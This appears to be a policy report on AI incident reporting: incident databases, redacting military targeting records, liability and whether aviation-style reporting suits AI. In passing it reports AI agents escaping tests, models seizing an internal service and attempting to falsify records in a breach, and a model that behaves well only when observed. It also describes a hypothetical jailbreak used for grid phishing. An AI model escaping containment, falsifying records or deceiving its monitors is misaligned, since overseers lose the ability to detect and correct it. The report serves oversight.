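The system's small size makes it easier to run. Countries file about 80 reports a year, and Nuclear Engineering International counted 443 working reactors at the end of 2019, which is roughly one report a year for every five or six reactors. A small team can read 80 reports carefully, but not the thousands of rejected targets that one military AI system might produce. But selecting so few events also lets a government leave out those that embarrass it.

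### What today's AI databases contain

The best-known public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, which editors and volunteers maintain, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely largely on news reports.

The AI Incident Database had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), up from 547 in September 2023. The OECD monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October. Because that figure includes hazards, it doesn't show that the OECD has found ten times as many failures. In September, for example, the monitor's results included a Chinese minister's warning about AI and national security. Wei and Heim observed that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025, so two collections can differ greatly without either being wrong.

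Incident counts also depend on where editors look. Of the 148 incidents Atherton added between May and July, 15 concern Kosovo because he searched its local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. In an earlier roundup, he described similar searches of Balkan media for incidents the database had missed.

Incident databases built from news reports contain very little about failures that companies catch in testing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified only 2% of the AI Incident Database's entries as happening before deployment. About half were intentional, and fraud was especially common. Journalists can interview the victim of a deepfake scam, but they will rarely hear about an agent that escaped from a test and did no damage.

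Military failures are similarly hard to see. The May–July batch includes the strike on the Minab school and a June 2025 accident in which a US Navy unmanned vessel reportedly capsized a support boat. The database added the boat accident at least ten months after it happened. It will probably never include a case in which an officer removes a water truck from a target list.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) concludes that these collections are better suited to public accountability than to government analysis, because the press probably covers only a small fraction of incidents. This is fair, but accountability is a good reason to keep them, since an editor can record the Minab strike without the Pentagon's permission.

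### CSET's federated design

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a "federated" system that would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports. One central authority would set the minimum information that every report must contain, and each agency could add what its own field needs. A health regulator could ask about the patient's diagnosis and a road regulator about the weather, but reports to both would describe the software in the same way. Analysts could then check whether a fault in a hospital's image model had also appeared in a car's.

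The case for a mandatory reporting channel rests partly on evidence from New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, more than 60 times the 176 reports that a national voluntary system received from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system asked only about the gravest events, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

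Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with helping to reduce operations on the wrong patient or body part, from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. That evidence is weaker, because counts this small can easily change by eight between years by chance.

For the reports themselves, Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose these fields, among others:

- the type of incident;
- the nature and severity of the harm;
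- technical data;
- the people and organisations affected;
- the context and circumstances.

They suggest collecting some of the technical data automatically, as a flight recorder does. For example, a system could save a snapshot of the model at the moment of the incident.

### One targeting record at four levels

A military record containing all those fields would be useful to investigators and also to an enemy. The people who need the record don't all need the same parts, so a database could give each group a version with only the parts it needs.

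Suppose an army's targeting software marks a truck on a desert road as an ammunition truck. An analyst and an officer approve a strike after 40 seconds, and it kills two men delivering water. The vendor later finds that the model relies heavily on how low a truck sits on its wheels. A full water truck under a tarpaulin sits about as low as one carrying shells.

| Field | Originating unit | Defence department and vendor | Allies and cleared overseers | Public | Reason for removing detail |
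|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2027, 02:10 | Same | September 2027 | 2027 | The exact time identifies the mission |
| Place | Map coordinates | Coordinates for the department; "desert road" for the vendor | Desert road | Desert road | Coordinates show where the force was operating |
| Staff | Names and roles | Roles | Roles | Two reviewers | Names invite reprisals and discourage candour |
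| Drone footage | Full video | Full video, without coordinates for the vendor | One still image | None | Footage shows how well the sensor sees at night |
| Software | Product and version | Same | Same | Targeting software | The product name tells an enemy what to study |
| Output | Ammunition truck, 91% | Same | Same | Military truck, high confidence | Many exact scores together could show which disguises work |
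| Review time | 40 seconds | Same | Same | Same | Nothing removed |
| Harm | Two drivers killed, with names | Two drivers killed | Same | Same | Families should decide whether to publish the names |
| Cause | Confuses loaded water trucks with ammunition trucks | Relies on how low the truck sits; vendor's full test data | Relies on how low the truck sits | Confuses some loaded civilian trucks with military ones | An enemy could exploit the flaw; the test data are a trade secret |
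| Correction | New version; check a second image | Same, with retest results | Same | Software update and a second check | Full retest results could reveal remaining weaknesses |

The unit gets less information about the cause than the department does. Its officers need to know which trucks the model gets wrong, but not why. If an enemy captured a laptop with the full explanation, it could spread its ammunition over more trucks so that each one sat higher. The vendor needs the footage and the exact model version to reproduce the error, but it doesn't need to know where the truck was.

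Allies and overseers have different needs, although they share a column. An ally that uses the same software mainly needs the cause and the correction. An inspector checking whether the army reported honestly must be able to open the unit's original record. Otherwise she would be checking a version the army had edited, and could miss an omission like the one in Cruise's reports.

Removing some details from the public record protects the army more than it protects its operations. The enemy often knows where and when a missile landed, so hiding the exact time and place from the public may keep little from the enemy, but it makes it harder for journalists and relatives to connect the record with the two drivers. The army should therefore have a separate duty to tell the families what happened, so that they don't have to search an anonymous database.

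### How readers could still identify the force

The public version doesn't name the army. But if 12 armed forces contribute to the database, for example, readers may be able to identify the army from news about what equipment each force has and where it is fighting.

| What the reader knows from the record | Forces that still fit |
|---|---|
| A contributing force made the mistake | 12 |
| It uses AI to identify trucks | 5 |
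| It was at war in 2027 | 3 |
| It was fighting in a desert | 1 |

None of these facts alone identifies the army, but together they fit only one. Removing the word "desert" would leave three candidates. That may still be too few, because each army knows whether it made the mistake, and the two that didn't could identify the third by telling each other so.

Publishing only totals doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the database shows that the three forces hit seven wrong trucks between them. If one force hit two and another hit one, they can combine their counts to work out that the third hit four.

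As a simple safeguard, the editor could publish a detail only if at least five forces fit the resulting description. In this example, the editor would have to remove the year and the desert. Readers would still learn that software confuses loaded civilian trucks with military ones, but not whether the problem was recent or arose in a particular landscape. The editor could also wait until several forces had reported the same fault and publish one lesson from all of them, but other users would get the warning later.

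The nuclear system mostly avoids this difficulty by limiting who can read a report instead of removing what identifies the plant. Its original reporting form has spaces for the country, the plant and the company that runs it. Allied forces could do the same. They would lose less information than if they tried to make every record safe for everyone to read, but each would have to trust the others to keep the records secret.

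### Grounds for withholding, and who reviews them

A defence department could give four serious reasons for keeping information from the public. Each should apply to particular fields in the database, and most should eventually expire.

- **Classification** protects operations and military capabilities. It is a strong reason to hide a drone's position during a war, but a much weaker one after the war has ended and the army has retired the drone.
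- **Trade secrets** can cover a vendor's training data and the design of its model. They hardly justify hiding how often the product fails, or whole narratives like those that Tesla withholds from its crash reports.
- **Personal data** includes the names of staff, witnesses and victims. An editor can usually remove these without losing the lesson.
- **Exploitable flaws** need protection until every user has installed a correction. That may take years if an ally still runs the old version, and some weaknesses in a learned model may never have a complete fix.

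Embarrassment is not on the list, but an organisation that judges its own refusals can easily present it as one of the four reasons that are. *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, addresses this risk in a proposed exchange for AI companies. Its writer, Gabriel Accascina, is a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA. He proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The organisation that had the incident could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers, but would not be the only judge of what was safe to publish.

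Accascina's rule suits the truck record well, because the footage and names could stay secret while the general lesson became public. For the rule to work, somebody must write the public lesson at the same time as the confidential report. If the army had to declassify the report first, the lesson might not appear for years.

Whoever reviews a refusal to share a record needs a security clearance, enough technical knowledge to judge the danger, and independence from the unit and the vendor. Courts are independent, and in the United States someone denied a government record can sue, in which case a judge may read the record in private. But judges usually defer to the military on national security, and a lawsuit can easily outlast the software version it concerns.

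A small panel of reviewers with security clearances could work faster. If the army refused to publish that its model confused water trucks with ammunition trucks, the panel could have 60 days to uphold the refusal, order the army to publish a shorter version or set a date for another review. The army could appeal to a minister or the defence secretary, who would have to give the legislature written reasons for overruling the panel.

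### Who should run the database

A regulator can demand evidence and order repairs, so it can host a mandatory system effectively, but it also frightens people who want to report their own mistakes. Britain's nuclear regulator can handle the international reports without causing much extra fear because plants must already tell it about incidents. An AI regulator might know nothing about a failure until it read the report, so the person reporting would be taking a much greater risk.

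*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) favours giving a government agency a strong role. Developers would have to present a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, and notify the agency of incidents afterwards. The agency would then help change developers' security and safety procedures, so reports would lead directly to fixes. But if a change that the agency had approved later failed, the agency would have some reason to play down its own role in the failure.

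Croxton and colleagues prefer a voluntary system at NIST, which would give earlier or fuller access to other reports to companies that submit their own. A company could keep that access by sharing an anonymous, redacted account of its own incident, and would lose it by refusing to share anything. This gives companies a reason to report, although a company with a very damaging secret might choose to give up the access. Croxton and colleagues estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year, but that was in 2024, before agents were so common, and for a voluntary system without military secrets.

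Industry could also run the database. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in which governments would be "non-controlling observers". Accascina praises its speed but objects that the companies closest to the leading AI markets would decide what counts as an incident. He compares SAFE to the management of internet names and addresses, which he says took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help design the categories and distribute the lessons, but not to see confidential reports or have a veto.

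None of these civilian hosts could easily hold the full truck record. A safety office inside the defence department could hold it, as long as the office did not answer to the commanders whose strikes it examined and outsiders checked its work.

An inspector general is better suited to auditing the database than to running it. Inspectors general investigate misconduct, so an officer would be unlikely to admit to one that she had approved a target without looking at it. As an auditor, the inspector general could check whether units had reported their incidents and whether the reasons for withholding information were genuine. However, the Pentagon's inspector general is not fully independent, because the defence secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or certain other secrets, although Congress must then be notified.

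A legislative committee can cut a programme's budget or call a general to testify. But its members have little time to read technical reports, and they may use an incident to attack or defend the government. A regular list of the lessons the department is withholding may be the most useful thing to send them. If the department had produced 40 lessons in a year and was still withholding 25, the committee could ask on what grounds it was withholding them and when each refusal would end.

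For armed forces, the best arrangement is probably for a defence safety office to host the database, an inspector general to audit it, and a committee to receive both the lessons and the figures on refusals. The safety office should also send de-identified lessons to a civilian body such as NIST. Armies and civilian companies increasingly use the same models, so a fault that first appears in a target list could also affect a hospital. The civilian body should send lessons to the safety office too, and these would usually need much less redaction.

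### Protection from lawsuits

The limited immunity for pilots who report to NASA does not excuse an airline from paying passengers it has injured, but immunity for AI companies could go much further. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that legislators would offer such immunity after the summer's escapes by AI agents. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public knew nothing about the agents until companies chose to speak. Hugging Face had disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI did, but outsiders rarely have that much evidence. Accascina accepted Flores's point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

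Victims can lose a great deal when the law protects reports. The radiologist's admission that night staff had stopped checking "routine" films could prevent another death, but it might also be the best evidence that the hospital was negligent. If the law keeps it out of court, the dead patient's family may lose a case they would otherwise have won, or never learn that they had one.

The law can lessen this drawback by protecting the statement but not the evidence behind it, as the American military's safety privilege does for witnesses. The family's lawyer could still obtain the films, the model's labels, the staffing records and the software logs, and could question the radiologist under oath about what she did that night. If the law instead protected everything in a report, a developer could attach its most damaging logs and then refuse to give them to the family.

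The radiologist needs the protection because a mistake could end her career. But the hospital and the developer can buy insurance, and freeing them from paying for harm would weaken their reason to prevent it. A legislature could protect employees' statements while leaving the companies liable. Companies might then report less willingly, so reporting serious harm would have to be mandatory.

Foreign victims of air strikes, by contrast, can rarely sue the military that bombed them. The water drivers' families had almost no prospect of a trial, so they would lose little if an officer's statement were protected from lawsuits. They might still want an acknowledgement, an apology or a payment, and the army could provide all three without revealing what the officer said. The vendor would benefit more from immunity, because it is a private company and a court might otherwise be able to hold it liable.

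## Does occurrence reporting suit AI failures?

Most designs for AI incident reporting borrow from occurrence reporting in aviation. Investigators can learn from aviation reports because several conditions mostly hold. Someone notices the event and can trace it to the system responsible, and the lesson still applies to the next version of that system. People can report without expecting punishment, someone has the power to order a change, and publishing the lesson does not help an enemy. Civil AI meets these conditions unevenly, and military targeting meets few of them.

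### Six conditions

Occurrence reporting depends on someone noticing the failure. A flight crew knows when it has rejected a take-off, though even aviation reporting misses a lot, as the unreported close calls near Washington showed. AI failures are harder to notice because a wrong output often looks like a right one. Anthropic, for example, took about ten weeks to find that its model had sent police a false tip. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure excludes incidents that went undetected. In targeting, a military force is much more likely to notice the loss of its own jet than a strike on the wrong truck.

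Air accident investigators can usually start with a known aircraft, its recorders and its maintenance logs. When an AI agent fails, the developer, a cloud provider and the business running the agent may each hold part of the evidence. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had broken into its systems. Armed forces have an advantage because they could keep all of a targeting system's logs in one place. But after the Minab school strike, people familiar with the inquiry still disagreed about whether the software had warned anyone.

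Lessons from incident reports stay useful in aviation because airliners change slowly. AI developers often replace a model within months, and a fault in the old model may disappear or take a different form in the new one. Lessons about procedures, such as who checks a target and against what information, stay useful much longer.

Pilots who report honest mistakes have legal protection, within limits. Health workers often expect worse treatment, partly because hospital leaders review most reports directly, as *Pathway to Excellence Designation, Nurse Work Environment, and Hospital Quality and Safety* (2026) notes. AI companies must consider lawsuits and subpoenas. An officer who approved a mistaken strike has the most to fear, and witnesses in the Minab inquiry have no safety privilege.

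Civil authorities differ in their power to order changes to AI systems. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model, while the California office that receives incident reports cannot order a developer to change anything. In the military, a commander can withdraw targeting software the same day, but outsiders can rarely force a commander to do so.

The three fields differ most clearly in how much they need to keep secret. In aviation, a published warning about a worn valve hardly helps an attacker. AI developers can safely publish most errors, but not a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards. In military targeting, a full explanation of an error could help an enemy exploit it.

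| Condition | Aviation | Civil AI | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the event | Usually, though many near misses go unreported | Often late, sometimes never | Mostly when the force loses its own people or equipment |
| Investigators can trace it to the system | Usually | Difficult when several companies hold the evidence | Possible if the force keeps complete logs |
| The lesson holds for the next version | Usually | Poorly for faults in the model, well for faults in its use | As for civil AI, and longer where old equipment stays in service |
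| Reporters do not fear punishment | Largely, for honest mistakes | Varies by employer; companies fear legal action | Rarely, after a strike that killed civilians |
| Someone can order a change | Yes, the regulator | Yes in the EU and for cars and medical devices; no under California's law | Yes, but mainly within the chain of command |
| Disclosure does not help an enemy | Mostly | Mostly, apart from security weaknesses | Rarely, unless an editor removes detail |

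A strength in one row does not make up for a weakness in another. An army may be able to withdraw faulty software within hours, but that doesn't help if nobody has noticed the fault.

### The proposal to copy other dangerous industries

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) argues in detail that existing US reporting rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms are promising templates for AI. Ortega reasons that frontier AI poses a similar danger, because the worst event in each field could kill thousands of people in a short time. The proposal covers only threats to national security from publicly deployed frontier systems.

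Before releasing a system, its developer would write a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then examine the system and its logs, look for the root cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their procedures, including those that had no incident.

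Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack. A developer that has claimed its safeguards resist jailbreaks discovers that someone has used a jailbreak to prepare deceptive e-mails to employees of an electricity grid operator. Six hours later it calls the agency, which warns the operator. Investigators find out how the jailbreak worked, build a set of tests from it, and require developers to run those tests before future releases. One company's report thus makes other companies' models safer, which is the main benefit of occurrence reporting.

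The best support for the proposal is that three industries with very different technology have arrived at similar rules. Their rules set fairly clear criteria for what to report and include events that hurt nobody. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator that a secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming. A laboratory must report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment even if nobody falls ill. California's AI law, by contrast, mostly requires a report only after deaths, injuries or a catastrophe.

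### How far the likeness holds

The comparison with other industries holds best for the deadline. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, laboratories have 24 hours, and airlines must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. An AI developer could meet a similar deadline with a short first notice. But misuse of a model may be less obvious than a crash, and Ortega does not specify how developers would detect incidents. A deadline that starts at discovery does not make detection faster, as with Anthropic's false tip.

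Nuclear power offers a good precedent for combining the powers to investigate and order changes, since one regulator has both. In aviation, the NTSB investigates, but only the FAA can make rules, and it often disagrees with the NTSB. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reports that the NTSB rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations after the collision near Washington. The FAA had still not agreed to require equipment that shows crews the positions of nearby aircraft. Ortega's proposal improves on aviation in this respect, because a single agency with both powers would avoid this kind of deadlock.

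*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should copy aviation by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators. A drawback of Ortega's agency is that it would combine roles that aviation keeps apart, so it would need a confidential channel for individuals alongside the companies' mandatory reports.

Its investigators would also have less evidence than the NTSB's. They would have no broken part to examine, such as a cracked turbine blade, and Ortega acknowledges that current tools cannot reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. They would mostly have to change the inputs and see how the output changed.

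The national security case fits the precedents least well. An American airline must report an in-flight fire, which a crew can recognise without consulting a document. Whether an event "weakens a claim" is a matter of judgement, and Ortega does not settle how strong the evidence must be. Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since fewer claims would mean fewer incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would close the loophole, but it would bring back much of the vagueness that Ortega criticises in the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to".

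A more basic difficulty is that frontier models upset nearly all the assumptions behind a traditional safety case, including fixed requirements and a complete analysis of hazards, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) finds, however, that developers can already write rudimentary cases, though cases for future systems will probably need significant research breakthroughs. Even a rudimentary case could help with reporting, because an event that contradicted it would show exactly where the developer had been wrong.

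The proposal's premise is its weakest part, because the number of people an accident could kill does not determine whether reports will make the technology safer, even if it gives a government good reason to want them. Nuclear reactors and airliners can both cause disasters, but their makers have not been equally able to learn from experience.

### Models change faster than investigations finish

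Downer (2017) traces that difference to how slowly airliners change in *The Aviation Paradox*. Regulators officially judge a new airliner by tests and calculations, but Downer argues that in practice they rely on the service record of earlier aircraft that closely resemble it. The specific corrections that investigators draw from failures stay useful because the next aircraft is so similar. For example, after two Comet jets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators learned that the corners of rectangular windows were causing fractures in the cabin, and airliners have had oval windows ever since.

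Concorde lacked this advantage because its design was so unusual that lessons from conventional airliners could not simply carry over to it. It made about 50,000 flights and had one serious accident, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. One accident is too few to give a precise rate, but Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

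The most popular AI models get far more use than Concorde did, so they generate plenty of experience, but they lack a stable design. The NTSB took a year to finish its report on the collision near Washington. If a developer replaced its model every four months, it would have released three successors in that time, and a recommendation about the original might be obsolete.

This objection is much weaker for failures that originate outside the model. A new model would not have fixed the unnoticed internet access in Anthropic's tests, or the disconnected databases reported in the Minab case.

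A developer can save each reported case of a fault in the model itself and run it on every later version, much as Ortega's agency would do with the jailbreak. Running the cases takes hours rather than a year. A failure would show at once that the fault had returned, though a pass does not prove that it has gone.

### Misuse and disputed outputs

Many AI systems cause harm without malfunctioning, as when a chatbot follows a criminal's instructions to write a convincing scam. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen capabilities, pose risks during development, or be used in unpredictable ways. A list of reportable events written in advance would miss some of these cases.

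But aviation reporting has always covered more than malfunctions. European crews also report laser attacks and their own mistakes. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used aircraft that were working properly, and the FAA responded by requiring reinforced cockpit doors. Ortega's definition covers misuse too, because a successful attack disproves a claim that the safeguards would prevent it.

Occurrence reporting is harder to apply to disputed outputs. If hiring software ranks an applicant 40th, there may be no correct rank to compare it with. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Regulators could avoid judging individual rankings by requiring a report when a court finds a decision unlawful, or when staff start to overturn far more decisions than usual. However, court rulings come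 late, and staff who trust the software will overturn few of its decisions.

AI also complicates counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong drug dose to 3,000 people. A separate report for each case could overwhelm the agency, while a single report about one patient would hide the scale. The developer could instead file one report on the fault and keep updating the number of people affected.

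### Catastrophes without a run of small precursors

Incident reporting is based on the idea that many near misses usually precede a major accident and share its causes, as *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains in a study of hospitals. The worst AI failures might not follow this pattern. A model that had learned to behave well when observed could go years without a reportable event and then do something disastrous at the first good opportunity.

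Nuclear power has a similar problem. About 400 reactors were operating in 2011, according to Downer. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, that record would have been too short to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. The reactors also differ so much that experts often dismiss an accident at one as irrelevant to others.

Nuclear regulators partly compensate by collecting reports of weakened safeguards, such as the containment that was out of action for eight hours. These reports can help them spot the risk of a large meltdown before even a small one happens. An AI developer could likewise report that someone had switched off a monitor, that a sealed test had internet access, or that a model had got past a control.

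The Hugging Face breach had such precursors, including the models' takeover of an internal service. This is good evidence that some serious AI incidents give warning, but it comes from models whose trial attempts to falsify records were easy to spot. Reports would offer little protection against a model that hid its actions well, and a developer would have to rely on containment and on tests that the model could not recognise.

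### Reports that nobody reads

Hospitals have already tried to copy aviation's incident reporting, with disappointing results. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) describes their aim, which was to spread warnings as quickly as aviation does. If a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, airlines everywhere may soon be checking the same wire.

Macrae argues that the reporting systems health services built were more like the filing cabinets British Airways had in 1989. The airline kept its past investigations in 47 four-drawer cabinets, and would have needed a very large staff to search them for trends. England's national reporting system had 1.7 million reported incidents. About a fifth were patient falls, and another report of an ordinary fall rarely teaches a hospital anything new.

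Macrae's explanation is that health care copied aviation's reporting forms without also bringing in people to investigate the reports. Airlines had investigated accidents for decades before they built their reporting systems, and they typically send reports to a safety team independent of line managers. Hospital staff often submit reports to their own supervisors. Hospitals then use the number of reports to monitor safety, even though it is a poor measure.

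American data support this account. The US health department's inspector general checked how hospitals had handled known cases of harm to patients. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 cases were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16%. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals investigated few of the cases they did record, and made improvements after even fewer.

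Making reports compulsory did not stop hospitals from underreporting. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 recorded cases that they were required to report to outside authorities. The sample is very small, but the hospitals already knew about all 15 cases. A legal reporting duty for AI developers could fail in the same way unless someone checks for missing reports.

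The AI Incident Database has repeated part of the hospitals' experience. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that aviation inspired the database, but that it has no investigators. Its editors began recording official responses from the companies involved, yet only 5.8% of new incidents had one. In a rare success, Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from published accounts of a crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Those accounts included official investigations, which had the technical detail that news stories lack.

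Researchers can still learn from a large collection of reports. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* describes useful lessons from a structured analysis of more than 60,000, although it agrees that health services collect too much data and do too little with it. Software can also help sort reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) studies how to match new ones to incidents already in the AI database. Matching could group reports of the same fault, but somebody would still have to find the cause and get it fixed. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reported incidents led to written advice on preventing a recurrence.

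An AI agency could avoid the hospitals' mistake by first working out how many cases it can investigate, then deciding what to collect. Ten investigators who each spent two months on a case could finish 60 cases a year. The agency could ask for full reports on serious or surprising events and accept automatic counts of routine errors. Macrae similarly recommends specific reporting criteria that change as new risks emerge, with a general category for anything unexpected.

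### Armed forces reporting on themselves

The Army had no near-miss reports from its helicopter crews around Washington, although the near misses endangered those crews. Soldiers have even less reason to report a mistaken strike on strangers, and their commanders may be slow to release an inquiry's findings, as they were after Minab.

Civilian organisations also keep failures to themselves, as the hospitals did with ten of their 15 reportable cases. In aviation, Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports complaints that national agencies have published too few accident reports to produce recommendations that could improve safety. It would be unreasonable to reject military reporting for falling short of a standard that civil aviation does not fully meet.

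Armed forces can also be frank when they have lost their own people. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, for instance, faulted the aircraft's own equipment as well as the American battery. Crews and commanders want to prevent another such loss, so aviation's methods should suit targeting software that mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles.

Occurrence reporting suits mistaken strikes on civilians much less well than it suits aviation, where most reports come from people who took part in the event and had reason to fear for their own safety. A military system would have to depend more on automatic logs, reports from residents and groups like Airwars, and auditors who check a random sample of strikes. Voluntary reports from officers could still explain why a team had stopped checking its targets, but they would rarely be the first sign that it had hit the wrong one.
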